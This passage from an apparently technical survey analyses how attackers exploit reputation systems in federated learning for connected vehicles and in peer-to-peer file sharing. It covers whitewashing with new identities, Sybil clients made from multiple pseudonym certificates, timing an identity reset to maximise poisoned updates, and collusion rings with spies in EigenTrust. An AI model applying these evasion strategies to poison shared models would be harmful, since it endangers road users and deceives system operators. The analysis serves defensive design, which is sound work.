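Most federated designs are far more generous than EigenTrust. The most generous is *Fast, Private, and Protected* (FPP; Assumpcao and Villas, 2024), which is designed to work with secure aggregation, so the server never sees any individual client's update. Instead, the server judges each round as a whole by asking clients how well the new model performs on their own data. If the average error has risen by more than 25%, the server restores the earlier model and multiplies the rating of every client that trained in that round by 0.85. After a successful round, it multiplies their ratings by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with higher ratings are more likely to be in the group from which the server picks the next participants.

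| System | Newcomer score | Possible range | What a new client can do straight away |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | 0 | 0 to 1 | Compete for the reserved 10% of downloads |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Train, with less weight than a proven client |
| Younesi's FLARE | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Train with full influence while the threshold is still 0.5 |
| FedTrident | 0.80 | 0 to 1 | Train with full weight |
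| FPP | 1 | 0 to 1 | Train with full weight and the best chance of selection |

Starting everyone at 1 is convenient for FPP because an honest client that shares a round with an attacker loses 15% of its rating and regains all of it after one successful round. But it also gives whitewashers the best possible N. An attacker that has spoiled ten rounds in a row has a rating of 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. A new identity resets that to 1, the same rating as a client that has never caused trouble. The server can still undo a ruined round, but its ratings no longer keep the attacker out of the next one.

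In Younesi's FLARE, a new identity can improve its rating while it waits to be selected. An attacker could register several identities in advance and let their ratings rise while it ruins the rating of the first.

Of the federated designs in the table, only OpenCLAW-Nexus, by Jia and colleagues, has a rule specifically against whitewashing. A new identity must wait 100 cycles before it can coordinate aggregation or take part in the most important votes. The listed restrictions don't include training, so a poisoner can submit updates at once. Each update's weight in the average is proportional to the client's rating multiplied by the size of its data set. With equal amounts of data, a newcomer rated 0.5 has 59% of the weight of a proven client rated 0.85. A client that poisons every round might fall to a rating of 0.14, and returning under a new identity would then more than triple its weight.

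The rating also makes up only 30% of the score used to select clients for training, while suitable hardware makes up 40%. Raising the rating from 0.5 to 0.85 adds 0.105 to that score, a difference a newcomer can make up with somewhat better hardware.

It is harder to tell whether an occasional offender gains by returning. Jia and colleagues report that the scores of nodes with a 40% failure rate fell below 0.40 after about 50 rounds, which would make a new identity starting at 0.5 attractive. But under the beta rule, a node that passes 60% of its tests should settle near 0.6, so it would do better to keep its old identity.

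They also ran the system with 10% node turnover per minute. More than 89% of training rounds succeeded, compared with 64% when the system chose nodes at random. Nodes that returned within 100 cycles kept their old scores, so the experiment tests honest interruptions. A whitewasher would return with a new cryptographic key, so the system would have no old score to restore.

### What FedTrident gives away

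FedTrident starts each vehicle with a rating of 0.80 and adds 0.05 for each good update. A vehicle that started at zero would need 16 good updates to reach 0.80. With 20 of 100 vehicles chosen per round, that would take about 80 rounds, but the simulated training lasts only 60. A typical vehicle takes part 12 times in those 60 rounds and would reach 0.60. Only about 13% of vehicles would take part often enough to reach 0.80.

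A newcomer is hardly worse off than a veteran, since every accepted update has the same weight and a client with a perfect record can be detected only one more time than a newcomer before being excluded. The system therefore imposes no dues on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's sense.

To put numbers on the whitewashing condition, suppose a vehicle poisons every update it sends and the test catches 90% of them. The table gives the expected number of poisoned updates that pass the test before the vehicle is excluded, if training goes on long enough.

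| State of the identity | Rating | Poisoned updates still to come (V) | Gain from a free new identity (N − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long good record | 1.00 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| Newcomer | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Newcomer after one detection | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Newcomer after two detections in a row | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Excluded | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

If clients can create new identities at will, a newly joined attacker does best by changing its identity after its first detection. An attacker that keeps one identity gets about 0.36 poisoned updates through before the server excludes it. One that returns under a new identity each time can send a poisoned update in all 12 of its appearances and gets 1.2 through, the same number as if the server kept no ratings. With 30 attackers, 36 poisoned updates get through over the whole run instead of about 11. An attacker that stays near the break-even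 point by poisoning 23% of its rounds gets only about 0.28 through.

A vehicle that abandons its identity just before the server excludes it also leaves its accepted poisoned updates in the model, because the unlearning step that Liu and Papadimitratos built into FedTrident runs only when the server excludes a vehicle. This is a serious gap if new identities are easy to obtain. The server could partly close it by also subtracting the updates of vehicles that disappear with a low rating, but it might then remove the contributions of honest vehicles whose owners sold or scrapped them.

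FedTrident could also make new identities wait before their updates count. Suppose the server tests the first four updates from each new identity but doesn't include them in the average or use them to change the rating. An attacker that keeps returning would spend about eight of its 12 appearances waiting, and would get roughly 0.4 poisoned updates through instead of 1.2. An honest vehicle would lose a third of its contribution. If the rule applied to the original vehicles, the model would make no progress for the first 20 or so rounds, because every vehicle is new when training begins. The server would have to exempt them, much as EigenTrust assumes that some early peers are honest.

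### Newcomers with rare data

In a file-sharing network, turning away an honest newcomer usually does little harm to anyone else, since a popular song is available from many other peers. In federated learning, a newcomer may hold data that no other client has. Suppose a fleet of cars has driven only in Spain, and the first cars in northern Norway join halfway through training with the only photographs of ice. Until their updates count, the model will keep making mistakes on ice, however many good updates the cars in Spain send.

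Reduced weight slows this learning down. If one Norwegian car with a rating of 0.5 joins 19 veterans at 0.85, and all have the same number of photographs, its share of the average is 3% instead of 5%. A waiting period of 100 training rounds would keep it out of a 60-round run altogether. When Jia and colleagues varied how much ratings count in choosing participants, training rounds succeeded most often at a weight of 30%. They attributed the decline at higher weights to excessive penalties for newcomers. They measured completed rounds rather than lost knowledge, so the harm from missing rare data could be larger or smaller than that decline.

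A low starting score also means that fewer false alarms are enough to exclude a newcomer, and unusual data cause more of them. The table applies FedTrident's penalties to three possible newcomer scores and shows the chance that a vehicle is excluded because its first updates are all flagged.

| Newcomer score | Detections in a row that exclude | Honest car, 10% flagged | Honest car with unusual data, 60% flagged | Poisoning car, 90% flagged |
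|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Three | 0.1% | 22% | 73% |
| 0.45 | Two | 1% | 36% | 81% |
| 0.15 | One | 10% | 60% | 90% |

Lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.45 raises the chance of immediate exclusion by eight percentage points for a poisoner and by 14 for the honest car with unusual data. The stricter rule therefore has the greatest effect on the vehicles whose data the model may need most.

FPP takes the opposite approach and looks for such clients. The server draws a group of clients and picks those on whose data the current model performs worst, because the model can learn the most from them. In the experiments of Assumpcao and Villas, nine of the 12 clients evaluated the model each round, and the six with the worst results then trained it. This rule would favour a car with the first photographs of ice, but also a car that has relabelled water as dry, because the false label makes each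 correct answer of "water" count as an error. Clients also report their own results, so an attacker could invent a bad one. The attackers in FPP's tests sent random noise or reversed updates, so those tests don't show how often the rule would select a label-flipping car ahead of an honest one.

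## What ties a rating to one vehicle

Instead of lowering the newcomer score, a designer can raise C, the cost of a new identity. Connected vehicles seem well suited to this because they need credentials to exchange safety messages, such as warnings of a sudden stop ahead, and the authority that issues those credentials can identify each vehicle. But engineers also designed the credentials to prevent anyone from tracking a car, and a server that rates a client has to track it from one update to the next.

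### How a vehicle gets its credentials

The European standards body ETSI sets out the process in a 2022 specification on trust and privacy for connected vehicles:

1. During manufacture, the vehicle receives a permanent, globally unique identifier and a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. An enrolment authority stores the identifier and the public key.
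2. The vehicle applies to the enrolment authority and receives an enrolment credential, its long-term proof of identity.
3. With this credential, the vehicle asks a second body, the authorisation authority, for pseudonym certificates. The authorisation authority checks with the enrolment authority that the vehicle is entitled to them, but doesn't learn its permanent identifier.
4. The vehicle signs its messages with a pseudonym certificate, which reveals neither the identifier nor the enrolment credential.

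ETSI lets one organisation run both the enrolment and authorisation authorities if it keeps their records separate, and a manufacturer can act as the enrolment authority. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report from an association of car and telecoms companies, divides the work further among separate authorities for enrolment, authorisation, registration, linkage and misbehaviour.

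ETSI distinguishes two ways to enrol and refers to IEEE 1609.2.1, a standard for how devices request certificates. A vehicle can use its own keys to prove that it is entitled to a credential, or the authority can rely on outside assurance, such as the request coming from a factory it trusts. Either way, a second enrolment should require a second vehicle, or at least a second communications unit. But ETSI doesn't specify how to guarantee that permanent identifiers are unique, so their uniqueness depends on how carefully manufacturers and authorities keep records.

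A federated server also has to know which authorities to trust. The European Commission publishes trust lists for the EU on a website it describes as a pilot.

### Up to 100 valid certificates per car

A car that signed everything with one certificate would be easy to track. ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for transport systems, summarises EU policy as requiring short-lived pseudonym certificates for routine messages. A car can also hold several at once and switch between them. ETSI lets vehicles build up a pool of certificates and leaves others to set its size. Draft EU rules limit each vehicle to 100 valid certificates, each lasting at most a week. Roadside stations, which have no movements to track, are limited to two.

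One car can therefore act as many clients if the server accepts every valid certificate as a client. If a malicious car registers 100 times alongside 99 honest cars, it controls 100 of the 199 clients and sends about half the updates in each round. It can train one model and send slightly altered copies for the rest. A single car could break Liu and Papadimitratos's assumption that fewer than half of FedTrident's clients are malicious.

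Closing registration before training starts would help only partly. In vehicular FLARE, cars declare themselves ready to take part and the server selects its pool of clients in advance. An excluded car can't join late under a new certificate, but it could register under several certificates at the start and keep some in reserve.

The authorities could solve this by issuing a separate certificate for training, limited to one per vehicle. Adding a second client would then require a second enrolled vehicle, however many certificates each vehicle holds for its safety messages.

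### Linking updates within a run and between runs

ETSI separates two kinds of privacy. Pseudonymity lets a vehicle use a service without disclosing its identity, while keeping it accountable. Unlinkability means that others can't tell that two uses came from the same vehicle. ETSI's example of what to prevent is someone linking two similar broadcasts that a vehicle made on different days. A rating that lasts several days requires such a link.

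The privacy loss can be serious because some training runs use cars from only one area. Liu and Papadimitratos suggest that a server might train with cars from one urban area after a sudden change in the weather. A server that could link clients between runs might learn that the same car was in Stockholm in January and Gothenburg in February. A few more places and dates could identify the owner.

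FedTrident links a client's updates across the rounds of one run but not between runs. A car that joins another run uses a different pseudonym certificate and a new network address, and its rating starts at 0.80 again. The reset gives another chance to wrongly excluded cars, but also to poisoners. A constant poisoner can expect to get 0.36 poisoned updates through before it is excluded, or 3.6 over ten runs, unless the authority revokes its credentials in the meantime.

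A rating can lose its link to a car even within a run. Liu and Papadimitratos describe pseudonym certificates that last for minutes to hours. If each round took ten minutes, a one-hour certificate would cover only six of the 60 rounds. With 20 of 100 cars chosen per round, only about one car in ten would be picked at least three times in those six rounds, and FedTrident needs three detections to exclude a newcomer. To keep its rating, a car has to use one certificate for the whole run or prove that its next certificate belongs to the same client, for instance by signing it with the old key.

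The week-long certificates in the draft EU rules would cover a ten-hour run. But if a car also used its certificate for safety messages, anyone who recorded those messages by the roadside could help the server work out where the updates came from. This is another reason to have a separate certificate for training.

A car may also remain identifiable from its updates after it changes certificates. Younesi's FLARE already measures how similar a client's successive updates are, and a server could use that similarity to recognise, under a new certificate, a car that mostly photographs snow.

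### Cars that are wrongly excluded, sold or repaired

Revoking a car's credentials keeps it excluded after the training run ends. In vehicular FLARE, the server reports each excluded client to the credential authority, which can revoke its current credential and possibly all its others. Liu and Papadimitratos expect this to remove attackers efficiently. Under ETSI's approach, removal could be slow, because ETSI prefers to refuse new certificates and let existing ones expire. The draft EU rules allow a car to collect certificates up to three months ahead. At 100 a week, a revoked car could still have about 1,300, more than enough for a ten-hour training run. The model 5GAA describes also includes a body that signs revocation lists, which let others reject a certificate before it expires.

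The credentials a car uses for training also authorise its safety messages, so a car whose credentials are all revoked can no longer send warnings that other cars will trust. If exclusion from training automatically led to full revocation, an honest car with unusual data, such as data from driving on snow, could lose the ability to warn others.

The enrolment authority in ETSI's system could impose a milder penalty by withdrawing a vehicle's permission to train without affecting its safety messages. The authority keeps a list of the services each vehicle may use and can change it over time. A wrongly excluded owner would still need a way to appeal, and the best evidence would be the labelled photographs, which federated learning is supposed to keep private.

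A car keeps its permanent identifier when it is sold, so the buyer of a revoked car inherits the revocation, perhaps without knowing. If ratings lasted between runs, the buyer would inherit those too, and an attacker could buy a car with a good record. The old rating might also be a poor guide to the new owner, since the labels on a car's photographs can come from driver feedback.

Liu and Papadimitratos count honest cars later taken over by malware as attackers. Excluding such a car is right while it is infected, but an excluded car sends no updates, so it can't earn its rating back after it is repaired. In ETSI's system, a vehicle renews its enrolment credential by signing the request with the previous valid one, so a revoked car would presumably have to enrol from the beginning.

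The enrolment authority knows each car's permanent identifier, so it could readmit a repaired car at a low rating once a workshop confirms that the malware is gone. This would require honest workshops, because a dishonest one could sell attackers false confirmations that let them rejoin.

### One identifier per setting

Friedman and Resnick showed that free name changes force a community to impose dues on newcomers, and they proposed a way to avoid those dues. An intermediary gives each person at most one special identifier for a particular setting, such as an auction site, but never learns which identifier it gave to whom. People can still use ordinary names, but everyone refuses to cooperate with those who do. Using the special identifier therefore commits a person to a single record, so the community can trust newcomers who have the identifier.

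The method relies on blind signatures. Friedman and Resnick compare a blind signature to signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The signature goes through to the letter, although the signer never sees what it says. The electronic version has four steps:

1. The person creates a new pair of keys. The public key will be the identifier.
2. The person disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random factor, and signs the request with a key tied to their true identity.
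3. The intermediary checks that this person has not had an identifier for this setting before, and signs the disguised key.
4. The person removes the random factor, which leaves a valid signature on the real key.

A small example with RSA, a widely used signature method, shows why this works. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the secret power (7 in this example) from the public values (33 and 3).

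Suppose the identifier is 5 and the person chooses the random number 2. The person multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7 to the intermediary. The intermediary computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns 28. The person divides 28 by 2 to get 14. Cubing 14 gives 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so 14 is a valid signature on 5. The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28, and a different identifier with a different random number could have produced the same 7.

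The idea is older than their paper. *Re: Pseudonyms and Reputations* (1994), a post on a cryptography mailing list, quotes Hal Finney's proposal to allow one pseudonym per person in each forum. An agency that could tell people apart would give each person one blind signature of a type unique to that forum.

An intermediary could still guess who owns a new identifier if it appears just after someone requests one, so Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random length of time before using it. A person could also borrow other people's true identities to collect several identifiers, though most people would be reluctant to lend theirs.

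For a fleet, the enrolment authority could be the intermediary and give each vehicle one identifier. The choice of setting then determines how long a rating lasts:

- **One run:** A car can't act as several clients, but every rating starts again in the next run.
- **All runs of the road-condition model:** Ratings last, but the server can link the car's updates from Stockholm to those from Gothenburg.
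- **One winter:** With ten runs, a rating would rest on about 120 observations instead of 12, and the link would end in spring.

In all three cases, the identifier itself doesn't link the updates to the car's safety messages. But the authority can't tell which car an excluded identifier belongs to, so it can't revoke that car's other credentials. It also can't, on its own, find a repaired car's old identifier. The owner could prove ownership by signing a message with the identifier's private key and then ask for a replacement, but this would reveal which updates came from that car.

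### Blocking a client without linking its updates

A blind-signed identifier still links everything a client does in one setting. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2008) object to pseudonyms for this reason in *Nymble*. The paper addresses websites that blocked everyone using an anonymising network such as Tor because they couldn't block only the few who misbehaved. Giving each user a pseudonym would let websites block only those few, but every user would lose some anonymity because of them.

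Anonymous blacklisting schemes try to keep users anonymous. In one common form, a user proves to the website at each visit that they are on the list of registered users and not on the list of blocked ones. The user does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that both statements are true and reveals nothing else. The website can therefore turn away a blocked user without linking other users' visits.

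Blacklisting doesn't make a second identity harder to get. If a user can register twice, the second registration is on the approved list and isn't blacklisted. A fleet would still depend on the enrolment authority to register each car only once.

Blocking also suits clear offences better than statistical suspicion, since a single false alarm would shut out an honest car. A more elaborate proof could show that a car has fewer than, say, three flags without revealing which updates were its own, which would give the server a crude rating. However, FedTrident also subtracts an excluded car's past updates from the model, which requires identifying them.

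Methods from electronic cash can enforce a simpler limit of one update per car in each round. A car could withdraw a supply of digital tokens from the authority, one for each round, and spend one with each update. The authority wouldn't see what the tokens looked like, and they wouldn't link the car's updates to one another, so the server would have no record from which to compute a rating.

### Other ways to make a second identity expensive

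If no authority enrols the clients, the designer has to tie each rating to something else that is hard to duplicate. The table compares the main options with vehicle enrolment.

| Method | What a second identity costs | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle enrolment, one client per vehicle | Another enrolled vehicle or communications unit | Vehicles without connected-vehicle equipment |
| Hardware attestation | Another approved security chip | Older vehicles and owners who modify their software |
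| Proof of personhood | Another person's cooperation | People who can't attend a check or refuse a biometric scan |
| Entry fee | The fee | People who can't afford it |
| Deposit | The deposit, if the server excludes the client | People who can't afford it; honest clients with unusual data may lose it |

**Hardware attestation** uses a security chip to sign a statement about the software a device is running. It could show that a car runs the approved training program and, after a repair, help show that the malware is gone. It can't show that the labels are true, so a driver who keeps labeling wet roads as dry in an unmodified car would pass the check.

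**Proof of personhood** gives each person one identity. One method is a "pseudonym party", where people gather in person at a set time, since nobody can be in two places at once. Others use iris scans or have people vouch for those they know. In a fleet, this would count people instead of vehicles. A rental company's 500 cars might have one owner, while a couple who share a car could register it twice. Proof of personhood would better suit federated learning on personal phones.

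**Entry fees** deter people in proportion to what the money is worth to them. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. In their game, players stay ten periods on average, and cheating gains one point. A cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game to pay for a new name, so the fee deters cheating only if paying it feels as bad as losing at least 1.1 points. A fee high enough to deter a rich player would feel like losing 111 points to a poor one, who would stay away because they can expect to earn only about ten points in total.

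Deposits cost honest clients nothing if the server judges them correctly. Suppose each identity requires a deposit of €50, which the server keeps if it excludes the client. An attacker who gets an average of 0.36 poisoned updates through per identity would pay about €140 per poisoned update. The 30 returning attackers in the earlier example, who got 36 poisoned updates through, would pay about €5,000 in total. That might discourage a prankster, but probably not someone prepared to cause accidents.

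How much an honest owner lost would also depend on how often the test wrongly flagged their car's updates. Over 12 rounds, the average loss would be less than 50 cents with 10% of updates flagged and €44 with 60% flagged, so the deposit would cost owners of cars with unusual data the most.

Some open training networks charge a fee and test each contribution directly. Gauntlet, deployed in 2025 on the Bittensor blockchain, let anyone register to help train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. It measured how much each participant's update reduced the model's errors, kept a rating for each participant, and paid them in the network's currency. Anyone who takes a new identity has to pay a registration fee and contribute useful work before earning much, so repeated whitewashing is unattractive to someone who wants money. This is less of a deterrent to a saboteur who doesn't care about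 payment. The network also excludes people without powerful processors.

Gauntlet's test would be harder to apply to a fleet because reliably labelled road photographs are scarce, unlike text for testing a language model. Honest cars with one-sided data could also fail the test.

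## When clients rate one another and coordinate their ratings

A server that tests every update itself doesn't need to rely on clients' reports, but some fleets can't have such a server. Jia and colleagues point out that competition, regulation and differing national laws can leave a group of organisations without anyone they all trust to run one. Rival car makers would be an obvious example. Their clients can exchange updates directly and decide among themselves which ones to use. This is called decentralised federated learning. In fleets that do have a server, it may still rely on clients to judge updates, for instance because it has no labelled photographs of its own.

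In both arrangements, as in file sharing, the clients that judge others may lie. Colluding clients can praise one another's bad updates and make false complaints about good updates from everyone else.

### Mutual praise and false complaints

The damage from false complaints depends on how the system combines reports. Under plain beta counting, ten false complaints lower the score of a client with 20 good outcomes from 0.95 to 0.66, even if they come from new identities. EigenTrust is less exposed because it changes negative local trust to zero, so a liar can only withhold the share of trust it would otherwise have given.

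When a peer falsely complains about another under EigenTrust, the trust it withholds goes to the other peers it rates. In the earlier three-peer example, the ordinary peer G gives 0.9 of its trust to the pre-trusted peer P and 0.1 to the malicious peer M. If G falsely reported that P sends bad files, all of G's trust would go to M. M's global trust would rise from 0.034 to 0.262, while P's would fall from 0.536 to 0.410.

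OpenCLAW-Nexus, the decentralised system by Jia and colleagues, uses votes instead. At least three clients evaluate each update. Each tests whether the update improves accuracy on a different part of a public set of labelled images, and the majority verdict counts as a good or bad outcome in the rating of the client that sent the update. If there are three evaluators, two of them can therefore collude to pass a poisoned update or fail an honest one.

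Suppose the system picks three evaluators at random, and honest evaluators together pass 90% of honest updates and 10% of poisoned ones. Whenever at least two of the three are colluders, they pass colluders' updates and fail all others. Under these assumptions, the ratings settle near the following values.

| Share of evaluators that collude | Verdicts they control | Rating of an honest client | Rating of a colluding poisoner |
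|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 40% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 |

When 20% of clients collude, false complaints lower every honest client's rating by 0.09 and mutual praise raises every colluder's by the same amount. At 50%, the poisoners rank above the honest clients. The table somewhat understates the damage, because it omits cases where the two honest evaluators disagree and a single colluder tips the vote.

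Voting should at least correct honest mistakes. If each evaluator is wrong about 15% of updates and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is wrong about only 6%. The error stays at 15% if all three always make the same mistakes. Jia and colleagues found that evaluators' errors were partly related and estimated the majority's error at no more than 17%, which doesn't guarantee that three votes are better than one.

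### What a partner is worth in EigenTrust

In the three-peer example, M trusts nobody, so the trust it receives from G goes straight back to P. M can do better by finding a partner, N, and agreeing that each will give the other all its trust. N has never sent anyone a file. With a = 0.2, the fraction of trust that returns to the pre-trusted peer at each step, the scores must satisfy four equations:

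- P = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × G
- G = 0.8 × P
- M = 0.8 × (0.1 × G + N)
- N = 0.8 × M

The solution gives trust scores of 0.472 for P, 0.377 for G, 0.084 for M and 0.067 for N. M and N together hold 15% of all trust, up from the 3.4% that M held alone, although nobody outside the pair has changed their opinion of M.

A short calculation gives the rule for any closed group, meaning peers that give all their trust to one another. Let T be the group's total trust and x the trust that arrives from outside in each pass. The group loses the fraction a, which returns to the pre-trusted peers, and keeps the rest. Once the scores have settled,

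T = (1 − a)T + x, so T = x/a

In the example, x is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.377 = 0.030, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.151. The formula doesn't include the size of the group, so two identities that praise each other would hold the same 15% between them as a thousand would.

| a | M alone | M and its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 30% |
| 0 | 4.8% | 100% |

When a = 0, the colluding pair keeps all the trust it receives. If P has all the trust at the start, the pair has 65% of it after 20 passes and ends up with all of it. A large a limits the colluders' share of trust but gives the pre-trusted peers more influence.

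In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) tested this kind of attack in a simulated market. Each attacker created fake accounts and exchanged positive ratings with them. One fake account measurably raised the attacker's EigenTrust score, and 50 fake accounts more than doubled it. Extra accounts help an attacker that also has real trading partners, because a larger share of the trust it passes on goes to the fake accounts and comes back to it.

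Traupman concludes that Kamvar and colleagues were wrong to call EigenTrust robust against collusion. But both sets of results fit the x/a rule, because the attackers in the two simulations started from very different positions.

### Rings and spies

In Kamvar and colleagues' threat model B, malicious peers send only bad files and form a ring in which each gives all its trust to the next. With 40% of peers malicious, about 10% of downloads were bad, nearly the same as when malicious peers acted alone.

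The ring fails because its members have no trust to multiply. Peers that send only bad files earn no positive local trust from good peers, so x and x/a are both zero. Traupman measured percentage increases, so the attackers in that market must have started with some trust. Kamvar and colleagues also note that without pre-trusted peers, the ring would raise its members' scores considerably.

A group that wants to benefit from mutual praise therefore needs some members whom honest peers trust. In threat model D, these members are spies, malicious peers that send only good files and divide all their trust equally among the cheats. The cheats send only bad files and pass their trust around a ring. With a = 0.2, a spy that holds 1% of all trust gives the ring 0.8% in each pass, which accumulates to 4% as the trust circulates.

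Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 good peers and 40 malicious ones, which they divided between spies and cheats in ten different ways. With 500 good uploads, the malicious peers got others to download about 5,000 bad files. The earlier strategy, in which every malicious peer sends a mixture of good and bad files, led to about 2,500 bad downloads for the same number of good uploads. EigenTrust still did better than random choice in every case, but Kamvar and colleagues think an informed attacker would probably choose spies.

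The division of labour also protects the spies' reputations, because they never send a bad file and EigenTrust doesn't penalise bad recommendations. In a fleet where vehicles rate one another, a spy would be a car that sends honest updates and votes for poisoned ones.

The results for rings also depend on honest score managers. The experiments include networks with up to 70% malicious peers, well above the 40% at which Kamvar and colleagues expect a coordinated group to influence the score calculation. Adding managers wouldn't help much, because when 40% of peers are malicious, the chance that they make up a majority of the managers falls only from 35% with three managers to 29% with seven.

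### Collusion measured in the Maze network

Simulated colluders behave as their designers expect, but Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007) looked for real ones in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*. Maze was a Chinese file-sharing network developed at Peking University, and its central server recorded every transfer. The records for one month in 2005 cover 161,000 users and 32 million transfers.

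Maze used points instead of trust scores. A user earned 1.5 points for each megabyte uploaded and spent at most 1 point for each megabyte downloaded, with lower rates for the later parts of a large file. Users had voted for this imbalance to encourage uploading. Two users could therefore create points by sending each other the same files. If each uploaded ten gigabytes to the other, both gained at least 5,000 points. One user uploaded the same three-gigabyte DVD image 29 times.

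Lian and colleagues found two main patterns:

- **Pairs:** Out of 28,000 pairs of users who had uploaded to each other, 73 exchanged more data with each other than they uploaded to everyone else. Larger groups were rare.
- **Stars:** One user created several accounts that did nothing except download from the user's main account, and dropped each account when its points ran out.

The stars show how colluders can exploit a generous newcomer score. New accounts started with 4,096 points, and downloading a three-gigabyte file used about 690. Each throwaway account could therefore earn the main account 22,500 points by downloading five such files from it.

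Lian and colleagues couldn't prove intent, since two friends with fast connections may also exchange a lot of films. But the suspected colluders mostly had neighbouring internet addresses, and many throwaway accounts were active for only a day or two.

Because the colluders could create accounts freely but had few computers, Lian and colleagues devised a better test by calculating the largest share of each user's uploads that went to a single machine. This share was typically around 10% for users who uploaded about ten gigabytes, and about 1% for the heaviest uploaders. But seven users had uploaded more than 50 gigabytes with over 60% going to one machine. In a fleet that allows one client per enrolled vehicle, each identity already identifies a separate machine.

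Lian and colleagues then ran EigenTrust on the Maze records. They divided each user's trust among others in proportion to how much data the user had downloaded from each, chose ten well-known users as pre-trusted, and set a to 0.1. Some of the 14 suspected colluders received low scores, but many ranked among the well-behaved users.

One of the high scorers, whom the researchers call Larry, had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, 29 of them to colluding partners. Larry had also sent 734 kilobytes to Ted, a pre-trusted user. That transfer raised Larry's trust eightfold and moved Larry from 1,905th place to 334th.

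The formula explains how so little data had such a large effect. Ted was the largest uploader of the month but had downloaded only 124 megabytes, so Larry's 734 kilobytes earned 0.59% of Ted's trust. As one of ten pre-trusted users, Ted received at least 1% of all trust in every pass. Multiplying 1% by 0.59%, and by the 0.9 that doesn't return to the pre-trusted users, gives 0.0053%, which is nearly all of the 0.0058% rise in Larry's score. A pre-trusted car that judges only a few updates would have the same problem, because each of its favourable verdicts would carry a lot of weight.

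EigenTrust also gave a low score to Wayne, an honest user who had uploaded files to 722 others. Most of them attended his university, whose members downloaded 15 terabytes from one another and 5.6 from outsiders, but uploaded only 0.17 terabytes to outsiders. Little trust therefore entered the university, and about a quarter of the trust its members passed on went to outsiders. By a rough version of the x/a rule, such a group holds about three times the trust that enters it, while a closed gang would hold ten times. Honest people who sometimes download from strangers therefore score lower than colluders who never do. Cars in a remote region that mostly exchange updates with one another could receive low scores for the same reason.

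### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, ruled out a large class of formulas by proving that no symmetric score that ranks some peers above others can withstand Sybil attacks. A score is symmetric if it depends only on who rates whom and how, so renaming the peers doesn't change it. Prost gives the example of PageRank when it returns trust equally to all pages.

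The proof relies on an attacker being able to copy the entire network. Suppose EigenTrust had no pre-trusted peers and divided 20% of all trust equally among all peers, along with the trust of peers that trust nobody. In the three-peer example, G would hold 0.44, P 0.42 and M 0.14. M now creates three Sybils, G′, P′ and M′, which rate one another exactly as G, P and M do.

| | Before the copy | After the copy |
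|---|---|---|
| G | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| P | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| M | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| G′ | – | 0.22 |
| P′ | – | 0.21 |
| M′ | – | 0.07 |

G′ has the same score as G, as it would under any symmetric formula, because the two halves of the network look exactly alike. The attacker was in last place and now owns an identity that ties for first. The attacker and its Sybils together hold 57% of all trust.

Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, lists a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric score remains vulnerable even if the attacker can add only one identity. Peers can also manipulate some scores without Sybils. If a symmetric score never lowers a peer's rank when that peer gains a new supporter, some peers in some networks can improve their own rank by rating others dishonestly.

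The copying argument fails when the formula treats particular peers differently. M can copy P's ratings, but it can't make P′ pre-trusted. EigenTrust is still unsafe, since M more than doubled its score with one partner despite the pre-trusted peer. Favouring some peer's position is therefore necessary for a formula to resist Sybils, but not sufficient.

### Scores from one observer's position

One natural approach is for each peer to compute scores from its own position in the network. *Web3Recommend* (Madhwal and Pouwelse, 2023) does this for music recommendations with personalised PageRank, in which every walk through the network starts at one user and keeps returning there. EigenTrust with a single pre-trusted peer is the same calculation from that peer's position, so personalised PageRank has the same weakness as EigenTrust. *Web3Recommend* therefore makes trust decay along each walk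 to limit what Sybils can collect.

Maximum flow limits them more directly. It treats each peer's trust in another as a pipe with a fixed capacity, and a peer's score is the most that can flow to it from the observer through all the pipes together. Suppose the observer has a pipe of capacity 5 to A and one of capacity 3 to B, while A has a pipe of capacity 2 to M and B has one of capacity 1 to M. M's score is then 3. M can create a thousand Sybils and connect them with pipes of any size, but everything they receive has to come through the pipes from A and B to M, so none can score above 3.

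Each of the thousand Sybils can still score 3 if the observer calculates their scores one at a time. Advogato, an early online community for programmers, dealt with this by calculating a single flow from trusted members to everyone else, in which each accepted account used up one unit. In the example, this method would accept at most three accounts among M and its Sybils. The limit depends on how much trust honest peers have given the attacker, so creating more Sybils doesn't raise it.

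Maximum flow doesn't stop an attacker from lowering other peers' scores. Suppose the observer has a link of capacity 3 to M and one of capacity 1 to C, and M has a link of capacity 3 to C. C scores 4 and M scores 3. If M withdraws its trust in C, C falls to 1 and M overtakes it. Loiseau therefore distinguishes score from rank. Under maximum flow, a peer can't use Sybils to raise its score, but it may be able to improve its rank.

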